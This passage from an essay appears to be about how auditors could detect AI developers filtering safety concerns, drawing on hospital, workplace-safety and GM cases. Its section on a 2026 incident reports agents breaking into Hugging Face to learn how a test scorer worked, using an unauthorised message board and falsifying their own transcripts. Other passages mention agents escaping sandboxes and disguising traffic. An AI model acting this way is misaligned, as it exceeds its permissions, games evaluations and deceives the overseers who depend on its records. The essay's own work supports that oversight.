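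Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) provide a better test in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*. They surveyed 1,390 employees of 38 contractors on a large American construction site about safety climate, then compared two records of the same firms' injuries: the log that federal law requires each employer to keep, and medical claims under the site's insurance scheme. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. The claims showed another 10.90 per 100 that should have been logged but were not, so about 78 per cent of the injuries that belonged in the logs were missing. The missing share was 81 per cent among firms with a poor safety climate and 47 per cent among firms with a good one.

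This is the strongest evidence that a climate survey can help detect legal filtering. The missing injuries had been treated and billed to an insurer, but they were absent from the one record the law required. The study can't show whether workers hid the cause from their employer or the employer left known injuries out of the log. Even at firms with a good climate, the log lacked nearly half of the injuries, so a good score is weak evidence that the official record is complete.

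Studies have had less success showing that climate scores predict harm. *Hospital Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (Rosen et al., 2010) compared 30 American veterans' hospitals and found no significant link between overall climate and complications in patients' records. *Exploring Relationships Between Hospital Patient Safety Culture and Adverse Events* (Mardon et al., 2010) compared 179 hospitals. Better scores went with fewer complications in nearly all of its 15 comparisons, but only seven were statistically significant.

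These results are less useful for detecting filtering than they seem. Complications depend on staffing, equipment and how ill the patients are, so a ward with frank but overworked staff can have many. Howell and colleagues found a weak link between staff surveys and report counts in English hospitals. This is more relevant, but report counts depend on both staff candour and the number of events. Probst and colleagues could separate the two because they had the medical claims.

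A developer could repeat their test with automated monitors in place of medical claims, checking whether teams with poor survey scores had flagged a smaller share of the events that the monitors found. With ten or twenty teams, the test could detect only a strong relationship. Until someone does this, the evidence for using such a survey at an AI company comes from building sites and hospitals.

AHRQ PSNet's *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (2024) calls the hospital survey "validated". This usually means that a questionnaire's developers have checked that respondents understand the items and that answers to items on the same theme correlate. Validation does not guarantee that people answer honestly when they think their employer might identify them.

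### Ten draft questions for an AI developer

There may be no published survey of frontier developers' staff about raising safety concerns. Discussion of why they might stay silent relies mostly on legal analysis and individual accounts. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) examine a bill in the US Congress that would protect people who disclose dangers at AI companies. They note that the bill does not stop an employer from retaliating through a worker's immigration status, and that courts have not settled whether remedies cover unvested shares, which staff receive only if they stay. The bill would cover contractors, but not staff of outside organisations that test models under a partnership. These gaps in protection are plausible reasons for silence, and a survey could measure how much they matter.

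Most of the questions below ask what happened to a concern after someone raised it. All are untested drafts and cover the past six months unless otherwise noted.

1. Did you see anything at work that might be a safety problem with a model or its controls? How many such things did you see, and how many did you raise with anyone?
2. Think of the most recent one that you raised. Could a colleague in another team find a written account of it today?
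3. Did anyone ask you to move a safety concern from writing to a call or a meeting? If so, did somebody write it up afterwards?
4. Did anyone tell you to copy in a lawyer, or to send a concern to one, when you were not asking for legal advice?
5. Did anyone change the wording of a concern that you had raised, or ask you to change it? Was the new version more accurate than yours, about as accurate, or less?
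6. Did you see an event get a lower severity rating than the people closest to it thought right? Did the ticket record their disagreement?
7. Did anyone ask you to hold back a conclusion that you had already reached? What reason did they give?
8. Did you leave something out of a written concern because of how a court, a regulator or a journalist might read it?
9. If a colleague wrote today that a model had hidden its actions, would the record still contain their original words in a month?
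10. Could you raise a serious safety concern without damaging your career here?

Questions 3 to 8 cover most of the forms of filtering described earlier, and the follow-ups help distinguish each form from innocent behavior that looks similar. Question 10 measures fear. If answers to it stay flat while more people say yes to question 8, legal caution is a more likely explanation than retaliation.

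The first question gives a rough estimate of how willing people are to speak up, though they forget problems they chose to ignore. Like the item about being a patient in one's own hospital, question 9 lets people judge the company without confessing anything themselves.

It is better to publish the percentage for each question and compare it with the previous year's than to average the ten answers into one score, because in an average a rise in calls with no write-up could cancel out a fall in lawyers copied in. If 300 people answer each year, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent on question 8 is larger than chance would normally produce (z is about 2.8), but with 100 people each year it is not (z is about 1.6). Asking question 5 again about ordinary product bugs would be a useful control, because the mandate is a more plausible cause if reviewers reword only safety concerns than if they reword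 everything.

A first survey now would also come too late to show how staff behaved before California's law took effect. A survey before 1 January 2027 would still provide a baseline for the New York and Illinois laws, and it could ask longer-serving staff whether habits changed in 2026. Answers from memory are weak evidence, particularly after a year of news about AI incidents.

The survey's results could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious legal department may prefer not to run it, or may commission it through counsel and claim privilege over the results. A respondent might also describe a real incident in a comment box, which could give the company knowledge that starts the 72-hour clock under New York's law. The NRC handles a similar problem by using focus group comments only in aggregate and asking anyone who wants action on a particular concern to contact the inspectors separately.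 A developer could put the same instruction at the top of its survey, with a link to the anonymous channel. Removing the comment box would be simpler, but without one Watts Bar would not have received its 1,203 comments.

### Small teams, refusals and people who have left

A developer's safety team may have 20 members. If the survey also collects role (three options), length of service (four) and gender (two), there are 24 possible combinations for 20 people, and a manager could guess who gave which answers. Dropping these questions limits the analysis but protects more people. An outside body should hold the raw answers and publish nothing for groups of fewer than about ten respondents. It must also avoid publishing results for overlapping groups, because subtracting the results for 38 people from those for a division of 40 reveals the combined answers of the other two.

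Small sites get few survey responses. AHRQ's *2025 SOPS Ambulatory Surgery Center Survey Database Report* (2025) covers 7,845 responses from 292 surgery centres, an average of 27 each, so one person's answer moves a typical centre's score by nearly 4 points. For a team of 20, it may be better to interview everyone. Interviewing the NRC's 10 to 20 per cent would cover two to four people, and a single focus group would take about half the team.

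The average response rate at those centres was 57 per cent. Suppose a developer with 200 staff matches it, and 20 per cent of those who answer say yes to question 8. The true figure could then be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the others would have said yes, to 54 per cent, if all of them would have. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who leave things out of written records for legal reasons may well avoid a written survey too. The usual remedy is to take a random sample of the people who didn't answer and try hard to reach them, ideally through an interviewer from outside the company. Twenty such interviews would narrow the range far more than sending everyone another reminder email.

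A developer's score can also improve because its critics leave. Suppose 30 of 100 staff say that records don't match what people raised, then 15 of them resign and are replaced by people who have not yet seen anything. The next survey shows 15 per cent, although the company's habits have not changed. Comparing only people who were there for both surveys doesn't solve this, because it also excludes the critics who left. An outside body would have to survey leavers, perhaps when they go and again six months later, once they have less to lose. Unvested shares and agreements not to criticise the company could still keep them quiet, which is one reason Gitau and colleagues propose that the bill forbid employers from using such agreements to discourage disclosures.

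Managers can also pressure staff to give more favorable answers. One senior leader at Watts Bar reportedly wanted a manager marked down for failing to control his team's survey responses.

### A list experiment, and how little it can show

Some people will not admit to sensitive behavior even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing themselves. The analyst randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I worked past midnight before a release" or "I changed teams this year". The other group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I left something out of a written safety concern because of how a lawyer or regulator might read it". Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them.

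Suppose the average is 1.8 in the first group and 2.1 in the second. Because the lists were assigned at random, both groups should have the same average for the harmless statements, so the extra 0.3 comes from the sensitive one. This means an estimated 30 per cent of staff have left something out, though nobody, including the analyst, can tell which ones.

The price is precision, because the harmless statements add noise. If each is true of 45 per cent of people independently, the count has a variance of 4 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.99. The sensitive statement adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which makes 1.20 in the second group. With 300 respondents, 150 in each group, the standard error is

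> √(0.99/150 + 1.20/150) ≈ 0.12

and the 95 per cent range runs from about 6 to 54 per cent. Asking 300 people directly would give a range of 25 to 35 per cent, if they all told the truth. Put differently, the list experiment with 300 people is about as precise as a direct question to 14. Matching the direct survey would take more than 6,000 respondents.

Two yearly surveys of this size could detect only a change of about 33 percentage points or more, so a list experiment at a developer cannot track the effect of a new law. It could still be worth running once, in the same survey as the direct question. If 5 per cent admit to leaving something out when asked directly and the estimate from the list experiment is 30 per cent, people are probably hiding it, although with 300 respondents even that gap is only just larger than chance would produce.

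The analyst can reduce the noise by choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that most people give similar counts. Cutting the variance of the harmless count to 0.25 would narrow the range to about 17 to 43 per cent. The harmless statements also must not all be true, or all false, of many respondents, since someone who answers "five" has admitted to the sensitive one. The sensitive statement must not change how people count the others, as it might if a nervous engineer gives a lower number.

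Using a coin works somewhat better. Each respondent tosses one in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes could come from the coin, so it proves nothing about the person. If 65 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, which again gives 30 per cent. With 300 people the range is about 19 to 41. The method depends on staff following the instruction, and someone recently trained in careful writing may be reluctant to tick yes to a statement about hiding safety information just because a coin landed heads.

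## Checking reports against raw records, and testing the channel

A survey works only if people admit what they left out. An auditor can avoid this problem by listing events from raw records that staff do not control, such as medical charts or system logs, and then looking for a flag about each one. The share of events with a flag is an estimate of the capture rate.

### Harms that hospitals did not record

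In 2010 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimated how often medical care harms patients on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people. Reviewers drew a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians then read the 420 cases they flagged. The physicians found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient.

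For the follow-up, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the HHS Office of Inspector General told each of the 195 hospitals concerned who the patient was and what had happened, and asked whether any incident reporting system had captured the event. The hospitals' answers covered 293 events, of which staff had reported 40, or 14 per cent.

Staff reported serious harms no more often than temporary ones. Of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, they reported two. This is a problem for any ratio that assumes serious events are hard to hide. A death is hard to hide, but its link to a mistaken dose of blood thinner can go unrecorded.

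The investigators also asked administrators why staff had not reported the other events. The administrators said staff had not seen 62 per cent of all events as reportable, for example because nobody had made a visible error, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened often. Another 25 per cent were of a type that staff usually reported. Had staff reported these too, the capture rate would have been 38 per cent. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 harms related to catheters. Hospitals train people to report falls, and a fall is easy to recognise. At an AI developer, an agent that reaches an outside server is more like a fall, and a model that gradually learns to tell its testers what they want to hear is more like an infection. A low capture rate for the second kind would be normal even without legal filtering.

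Fear of lawsuits is not among the reasons given, but this is weak evidence that it played no part. The explanations came from administrators two years later, not from the nurses who had stayed silent, and few administrators would tell a federal investigator that they worried about being sued. The inspector general's office also warned that some hospitals might have withheld existing reports because of confidentiality or liability, in which case the true capture rate was above 14 per cent. Legal caution can therefore distort the audit as well as the reports. This is less of a risk when auditors search the files themselves than when they ask the company what it has.

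The hospital had also not kept the full reports for 21 of the 40 reported events. It could supply only archived details, often just the type of event and the date, so nobody could compare what the nurse first wrote with what the hospital later believed.

### Events that hospitals knew about and had to report

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had failed to capture 49 per cent of 266 harm events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 per cent, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals miss almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The earlier figure was 86 per cent, but the new study also counted other surveillance systems. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, they had found 54 per cent by reviewing medical records and 40 per cent through real-time monitoring of patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's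 *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better detection and broader counting, rather than from nurses reporting more freely.

The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, and 16 per cent did not meet the hospital's own criteria, which at several hospitals covered only serious injury or death (*Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, Becker's Hospital Review). A developer that told staff to report only what the statute calls a critical safety incident would create the same kind of gap.

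The companion memo, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), is the closest match to a reporting mandate. CMS runs Medicare. Hospitals had captured 94 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths. With only 15 events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. The office counted "don't know" as not reported, so five is a minimum.

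Misreading the rules probably explains part of the gap. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff believed the patient had it on arrival, in which case Medicare would not have required a report. The inspector general's physicians found from the record that it developed more than three days after admission. The entry "present on admission" would look the same whether the mistake was honest or convenient. The dated chart can show that the entry was wrong, but an auditor would need the discussion behind it to learn why somebody chose it.

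In the 2008 sample, reports went missing at an earlier step. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events, and they reported three. A news summary, *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, quotes the inspector general's view that hospitals had mostly failed to identify the events, rather than failing to report events they knew about. An audit of a frontier developer should measure separately whether events in the logs were flagged and whether flagged events that meet the legal definition were reported. Legal filtering can occur at both steps, and a company may have a perfect record at the second because it lost events at the first.

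### Why checking employers' injury logs found so little

Probst and colleagues compared building firms' injury logs with medical claims, an independent source. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, also audits those logs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed the audits in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009).

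Each year OSHA audited the records of about 250 of some 130,000 worksites in the high-hazard industries it surveyed, or about one in 520, according to Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy*. Inspectors did not always have to interview workers, and without interviews they could only compare the employer's log with the employer's other paperwork. According to EHS Today, the audits took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left, and OSHA did not check eight high-hazard industries because its list of industry codes was out of date.

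ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks* reports that about a third of the health providers the GAO surveyed said they had been pressed to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid filing an injury report. According to the article, the GAO did not find the national injury figures to be wrong, but found that OSHA could make them more accurate by checking employers' data independently. The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, welcomed the review and acknowledged that intimidation might discourage workers from reporting.

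If a company persuades a clinic to treat a deep cut with a plaster, the injury appears in neither the employer's log nor the medical claims, so an audit comparing the two finds no discrepancy. The clinician's counterpart at an AI developer is whoever decides which of an agent's actions to log and how long to keep the logs. Auditors should therefore check that logging settings did not change between the periods they compare. They should also return every quarter, because after two years the chat messages, like OSHA's witnesses, may no longer be available.

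### Sixty matches, then forty

Suppose auditors draw 120 events from a developer's system logs for the six months before a reporting mandate and another 120 for the six months after. They find a matching flag for 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, so the capture rate falls from 50 to 33 per cent. To test whether chance could explain this, they pool the two groups, which gives an overall rate of 100/240, or 0.417:

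> z = (0.500 − 0.333) / √(0.417 × 0.583 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 2.6

Comparing the raw counts, 60 and 40, gives a z of only 2.0, because that test allows for random variation in the number of events, which the auditors have fixed at 120.

The estimate is still rough, with a 95 per cent range for the fall of about 4 to 29 percentage points. A four-in-five chance of detecting a smaller fall, from 50 to 40 per cent, would require about 390 events in each period. Most developers would need automated help to find that many.

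The result also depends on three choices that the auditors make before they count anything:

- **What counts as an event.** Reviewers should decide whether something in the logs deserved a flag before they know whether it got one. The physicians in the hospital study worked in this order. Otherwise hindsight creeps in, and an unflagged event starts to look trivial because nobody flagged it.
- **What counts as a match.** A message that names the run and the hour is an easy match. "Something odd with the overnight jobs" could refer to three events or none. Two reviewers should judge the doubtful cases separately, using the same rules for both periods.
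- **Which runs to include.** As with automated monitors, the sample should include only runs that a person reviewed.

Even then, a fall in the capture rate shows only that staff flagged a smaller share of events, perhaps because they were tired or new to the job. Auditors can draw a second sample of events outside the mandate, such as ordinary service outages. If staff still flag those at the old rate, tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall.

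### Events in neither source

Logs miss events too. Suppose that in the six months after the mandate, staff raised 80 flags in all. Forty matched events in the logs, and the other 40 concerned things the logs did not show, such as misleading answers that a model gave a tester in conversation. Staff flagged a third of the logged events (40 of 120). If they also flagged a third of all events, their 80 flags imply a total of

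> 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

Using the capture-recapture method again gives an estimated total of about 240 events, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 200 to 280. Logs and staff together found 160 events, so about 80 were missed by both.

As with the monitors, the total comes out too low if staff and logs both catch mainly the blatant events. Suppose half of the 120 logged events were blatant and half subtle. Staff raised 50 flags about blatant events, 30 of which matched the logs, and 30 flags about subtle ones, 10 of which matched. The estimate is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 for blatant events and 60 × 30 / 10 = 180 for subtle ones. The total is now 280, and the estimated number of events missing from both sources rises from 80 to 120. Splitting the sample helps only with differences that the auditors can see. Some events will be subtle in ways that neither an engineer nor a log search would pick up,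 so 280 is probably also too low.

The effect of legal filtering on the estimate depends on which flags disappear. If staff stop writing down half their flags at random, flags fall from 80 to 40 and matches from 40 to 20. The estimated total stays at 240 while the capture rate halves, correctly indicating a drop in reporting. But people worried about the law are more likely to leave out sandbox escapes than strange conversations, and logs record escapes well. If 20 flags go missing and all of them concern logged events, 60 flags and 20 matches remain, and the estimate jumps to 360 although no more events occurred. A sudden rise in the estimated total just after a mandate begins is a reason to check which kinds of flag have gone missing.

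### The records an auditor would need

Matching shows whether a flag exists, but most forms of filtering change a flag without removing it. To detect these changes, auditors need the whole escalation record, including versions no longer in use.

| Form of filtering | Records to compare | Possible sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not writing things down | System logs, chat, times of calls and meetings | The logs show an event and the people on duty held a call, but nobody wrote it up | The call was about something else |
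| Rewording | Original message and every edit to the ticket | A fact about escape or concealment disappears and no new evidence explains why | Later analysis disproved it |
| Classifying below the threshold | Every severity label with its date and author, and the scale in force that day | The label drops first and the reasons appear afterwards | New facts lowered the severity |
| Routing under legal privilege | Recipient lists and the log of documents withheld as privileged | The ticket goes quiet when a lawyer joins, while engineers' findings appear only among the withheld documents | The engineers had finished their work |
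| Delay | Time stamps for the event, message, ticket and decision | Weeks pass with no recorded work | The team was waiting for a test result |
| Narrowing the audience | Recipients and access permissions over time | Safety staff lose access soon after the flag | An unpatched vulnerability made secrecy necessary |

Suppose an engineer posted at 09:40 that an agent had left its sandbox and seemed to have disguised its traffic. The system logs put the first outside request at 02:14. The colleague on call opened a ticket at 10:05 and pasted in the message. A lawyer joined the ticket at 15:10, and at 15:30 somebody replaced "disguised its traffic" with "generated unusual traffic". At 16:00 the severity was lowered from two to four, the lowest grade. No single entry would look worrying, but together they show that the wording changed 20 minutes after a lawyer joined and that the severity was lowered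 after the wording changed. If the ticket also contains an analysis from 15:20 showing that the traffic used a standard encoding, the edit was a correction. If it contains no such analysis, the auditors should ask the person who made the edit why they changed the wording.

Auditors would compare the first and last versions of many tickets, because one ticket cannot show a pattern. Two readers who know neither the dates nor the final classification could mark whether each version mentions an escape, concealment or contact with outside systems. Auditors would then calculate the share of tickets that lost such a fact without evidence to justify removing it. Software can do the first pass, but people should check the cases it finds, because "disguised" and "encoded" may mean the same thing to one team and not to another.

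The log of withheld documents needs the most careful reading. It normally lists each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, but not its contents. Auditors can still compare the share of documents withheld in different incidents. If lawyers withhold a tenth of the documents about an ordinary outage and nine-tenths of those about a model that deceived its testers, the second incident may simply have raised more legal questions. A factual timeline that exists only among the withheld documents is harder to explain, because the engineers needed one to fix the problem.

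The hospitals that kept only the type and date of an event would fail nearly every row of this table. A company that overwrites edits in its ticketing system has the same problem, whatever its motives. Auditors should ask about retention first, because without the original text they can still measure delay and reclassification but not rewording.

### What outside researchers read after the Hugging Face attack

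Few outsiders have seen raw records from inside a frontier developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the two main sets of records they used: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agent runs, including the model's written reasoning at each step.

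In July, OpenAI said that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. From the records, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. It estimated that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An honest summary could still have gotten the motive wrong, because the motive appeared only in the agents' reasoning.

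Arnold and Llerena had doubted that California's deception category applied to the event, partly because the facts public in July did not show whether the agents had hidden anything. METR found that agents had tried to work out how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. This is evidence of concealment, but the transcripts cannot establish whether the event also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Because an agent's transcript may contain falsified passages, auditors also need a second log that the agent cannot write to.

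After its first visit, METR had questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together. After the second, it pointed out that they were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set, which still lacked a small part of the agents' communication. METR praised the company's openness, and nothing in its report suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead. But an auditor who visits once and accepts the first data it receives will usually be working with a sample that the company selected.

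The other difficulty was that each transcript was extremely long, so the researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. They did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name. Errors of this kind could easily make an ordinary phrase in an engineer's ticket look like evidence of a cover-up, or hide a real cover-up.

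OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. It allowed METR to publish 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The most useful records for detecting legal filtering were outside the scope of METR's investigation, which covered the agents' actions but not OpenAI's own investigation process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether an engineer flagged something odd during that week, what words they used or who read them, and METR's report contains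 no evidence either way. A matching audit would check METR's excellent list of events against the flags, but nobody has done this.

### METR's proposal for outside investigations

Shortly before that work began, METR had proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder, an investigation would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower initial investigations could provide the basic facts sooner.

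The investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested retraining a model without certain parts of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. These methods would help explain why a model misbehaved, but only the interviews would help show what the company did with its staff's warnings, and people may not remember what they wrote even a month earlier. Adding the tickets, their edit histories and the log of withheld documents would be a small request compared with access to the models.

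Regular reviews could also supply events to match against internal reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An auditor could ask each company which of its incidents had been flagged before METR asked about them.

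The sample would be small. Spread evenly, 44 incidents make 11 per company, and if a company had flags for five of its 11, its true capture rate could be anywhere from 17 to 77 per cent. If a company supplied an incident to METR, someone at the company must already have recorded it, so including that incident would make the capture rate look too high. The most informative incidents would be those that METR found in raw logs by itself.

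### Four inquiries to nearly 250 companies

An audit of past records can only cover concerns that somebody had the chance to raise. Sending a test report through the channel checks the channel itself. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the integrity hotlines of nearly 250 firms this way in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), and later published the study in a journal as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020).

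He sent each firm four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each described possible misconduct and asked what to do about it. He asked about misconduct that might still happen because such an inquiry called for an answer, which he could time and read. If he had reported past misconduct, the firm could have dealt with it internally without his seeing any response.

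Soltes found that one firm in five had at least one obstacle on its phone, web or email channel. The 12 kinds of obstacle included disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and links to the wrong page, and many would have stopped a report altogether. The firms could have found these faults with a simple test, such as a phone call. American law effectively requires listed companies to have an anonymous channel for accounting complaints, but auditors' usual duties do not include checking that it works, and regulators had not historically checked either.

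Once an inquiry got through, more than 90 per cent of firms responded in good time, and most asked for more detail before giving advice. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore their hotlines. But firms that he predicted to have weak internal controls answered the bribery inquiry by saying it was acceptable to go ahead, and did not ask for more information. Thirteen per cent of firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and these firms were more likely to have weak controls or recent regulatory violations.

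A quick reply does not mean that anyone investigated. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Over two years, more than seven calls had described the same theft, and nobody had properly followed them up. The manager estimated that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000, but it exceeded $100,000. An outside tester would probably have rated the hotline well, because the phone worked and people recorded what callers said.

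### Planting a concern at an AI developer

An outside researcher cannot simply repeat this study at a frontier developer, because the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires is for covered employees. The inquiry would have to come from an employee authorised by the company or a regulator, or from an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff).

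The simplest test is whether someone can find the channel without asking a manager, whether it accepts anonymous reports, and whether the promised monthly update arrives. At a single company, each of these questions has a yes-or-no answer, and any "no" is worth fixing. Soltes's one-in-five figure gives some idea of how likely a fault is, but the firms he studied had built their channels years earlier, under a different law.

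The more useful test tracks what happens to the wording of a planted report. The tester writes a concern containing a few specific facts, for example that an agent reached an outside server and that its logs did not match its actions, and leaves a sealed copy with someone outside the company. Three months later, an auditor compares the sealed copy with the escalation record and the quarterly summary for directors. If the summary mentions only "a configuration query", the auditor knows exactly what was removed and can trace the edit. Ordinary audits can rarely make this comparison, because the original wording may never have reached the record.

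If the company waters down one concern in five, a test with a single planted concern will fail to detect the practice four times out of five. Planting fourteen concerns would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case.

A more ambitious design would send pairs of concerns that describe the same facts, one using the word "concealed" and the other "did not record". Any difference in handling would then be due to the wording or to chance. Suppose reviewers ask for a phone call in 30 per cent of the "did not record" cases and 60 per cent of the "concealed" ones. The test would need about 42 concerns of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that gap. The total of 84 is more than twice the yearly volume estimated earlier for a developer with 2,000 employees, so the people running the channel would notice long before the experiment ended.

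None of these tests measures whether staff would use the channel when they had a real concern. The tester has been told to report and risks nothing by doing so, whereas an engineer with unvested shares may know the channel works and still stay quiet. The tests also don't cover chat and tickets, where most flags begin, unless somebody plants concerns there too. A team of 20 people who know each other's work would soon recognize a planted incident as fake.

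A planted concern can also do damage. Engineers might halt a training run or wake colleagues over an escape that never happened. A convincing report might also trigger New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, and an employee who submits a false one without authorisation might lose whistleblower protection. Soltes's approach avoids most of this by asking for advice. A tester could write that a colleague wants to rerun an agent test that may have reached an outside server last time, and ask whether anyone needs to know first. Someone senior outside the reporting chain should hold the sealed copy and be able to stop the test before anyone drafts a report to the state.

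## What investigations and whistleblowers show

A planted concern shows how a company handles a made-up problem, and planting one usually requires the company's consent. How companies handle real concerns tends to come out when a disaster brings in investigators with access to the files or when an employee goes public. The best-documented case is General Motors (GM), which had long been legally required to report safety defects to a government agency.

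### How "stall" disappeared from a service bulletin

GM fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee hit the key. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. Engineers were investigating complaints of stalling by 2004, but GM did not recall the cars until February 2014, after more than a dozen deaths. Its board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

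One of his findings is a clear example of rewording. According to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), the first draft of a bulletin to dealers said that the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word. The version sent in December 2005 to dealers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator, mentioned only that a driver might accidentally turn off the ignition. The quality manager who wrote the draft told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it suggested that GM should recall the car instead of issuing a bulletin. Others at GM confirmed that they had worried about attracting NHTSA's attention.

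American law made that worry reasonable. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) explains that a carmaker must notify the agency within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. The deadline starts when the company reaches that conclusion, as California's 15-day deadline may, so keeping safety language out of the documents made it less likely that GM would ever formally reach it.

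But the edit does not show that anyone was hiding a defect they knew to be deadly. Engineers generally thought a stalled car was safe because the driver could steer it to the roadside, according to a passage of the Valukas report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group that criticised the report. Valukas found that the engineers didn't know the airbags switched off when the key turned. An auditor who compared the draft with the final bulletin would have found the missing word, but would have needed the interviews to learn why it was removed, and could still have overestimated what the editors knew.

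### Nearly 70 words to avoid

NHTSA attached to its order a set of slides from a training session that GM held for interior-trim engineers in January 2008. Most of the slides cover ordinary matters such as headliners and floor mats. The last dozen are about how to write documents, and they list nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid. Many are absurd in an engineering report ("rolling sarcophagus", "Kevorkianesque"), but the list also contains "safety", "defect", "failed", "serious" and "problem". Another slide suggests replacements:

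| Word to avoid | Replacement | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | "Broke & separated 10mm", or a similar measurement | More exact |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification | More exact |
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter | Vaguer |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications | Weaker |
| Defect | Does not perform to design | Loses the term that the law uses |

The same lesson therefore taught engineers both to write better and to filter, and someone who took the course in good faith could easily have missed the difference.

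GM reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars and judged that 34 per cent contained inappropriate language, such as opinions. One comment it considered unhelpful said that something dangerous had almost caused an accident. Its example of a good comment described wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. The wiper comment would help an engineer more, but a description of the part may leave out what a driver who nearly crashed knows about the severity of the fault.

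An auditor could run the same count at an AI developer. If 34 per cent of 150 flags used words such as "concealed" or "dangerous" before a course on careful writing and 20 per cent of 150 did afterwards, the fall would be larger than chance normally produces (z is about 2.7). Comparing totals would require far more flags. A fall would show only that the course changed people's vocabulary, so the auditor would still have to check whether the later flags reported the same facts.

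The slides suggest several motives. Worry about lawsuits is the most prominent, and the reporting duty is at most one of the others. The slides quote memos from other carmakers, including one that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at a trial. They also show headlines about recalls and prompt engineers to imagine their words in a newspaper.

In the 2014 order, GM admitted that it had notified NHTSA late and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum civil penalty. It also agreed to train staff to discuss defects openly and to disavow the kind of advice in the slides. The order also bars GM from delaying a meeting about a possible recall because it has not yet found the cause or a remedy. Most of the order lasted three years, but these commitments have no end date.

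### Meetings without notes

Several GM employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. As a result, GM had no clear record of who attended many committee meetings or what they decided. No witness could name a lawyer who had given that instruction, no lawyer admitted giving it, and the team found no document that contained it. Valukas compared it to an urban myth that employees passed on to one another for years.

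Legal filtering at GM happened without anyone in charge of it. A regulator who asked for the company's policy on notes would have found nothing wrong. The only trace in the files was the lack of minutes, but busy or disorganised committees also fail to keep them. Asking about unwritten rules, as nuclear inspectors do, would have been more useful than any search of the files.

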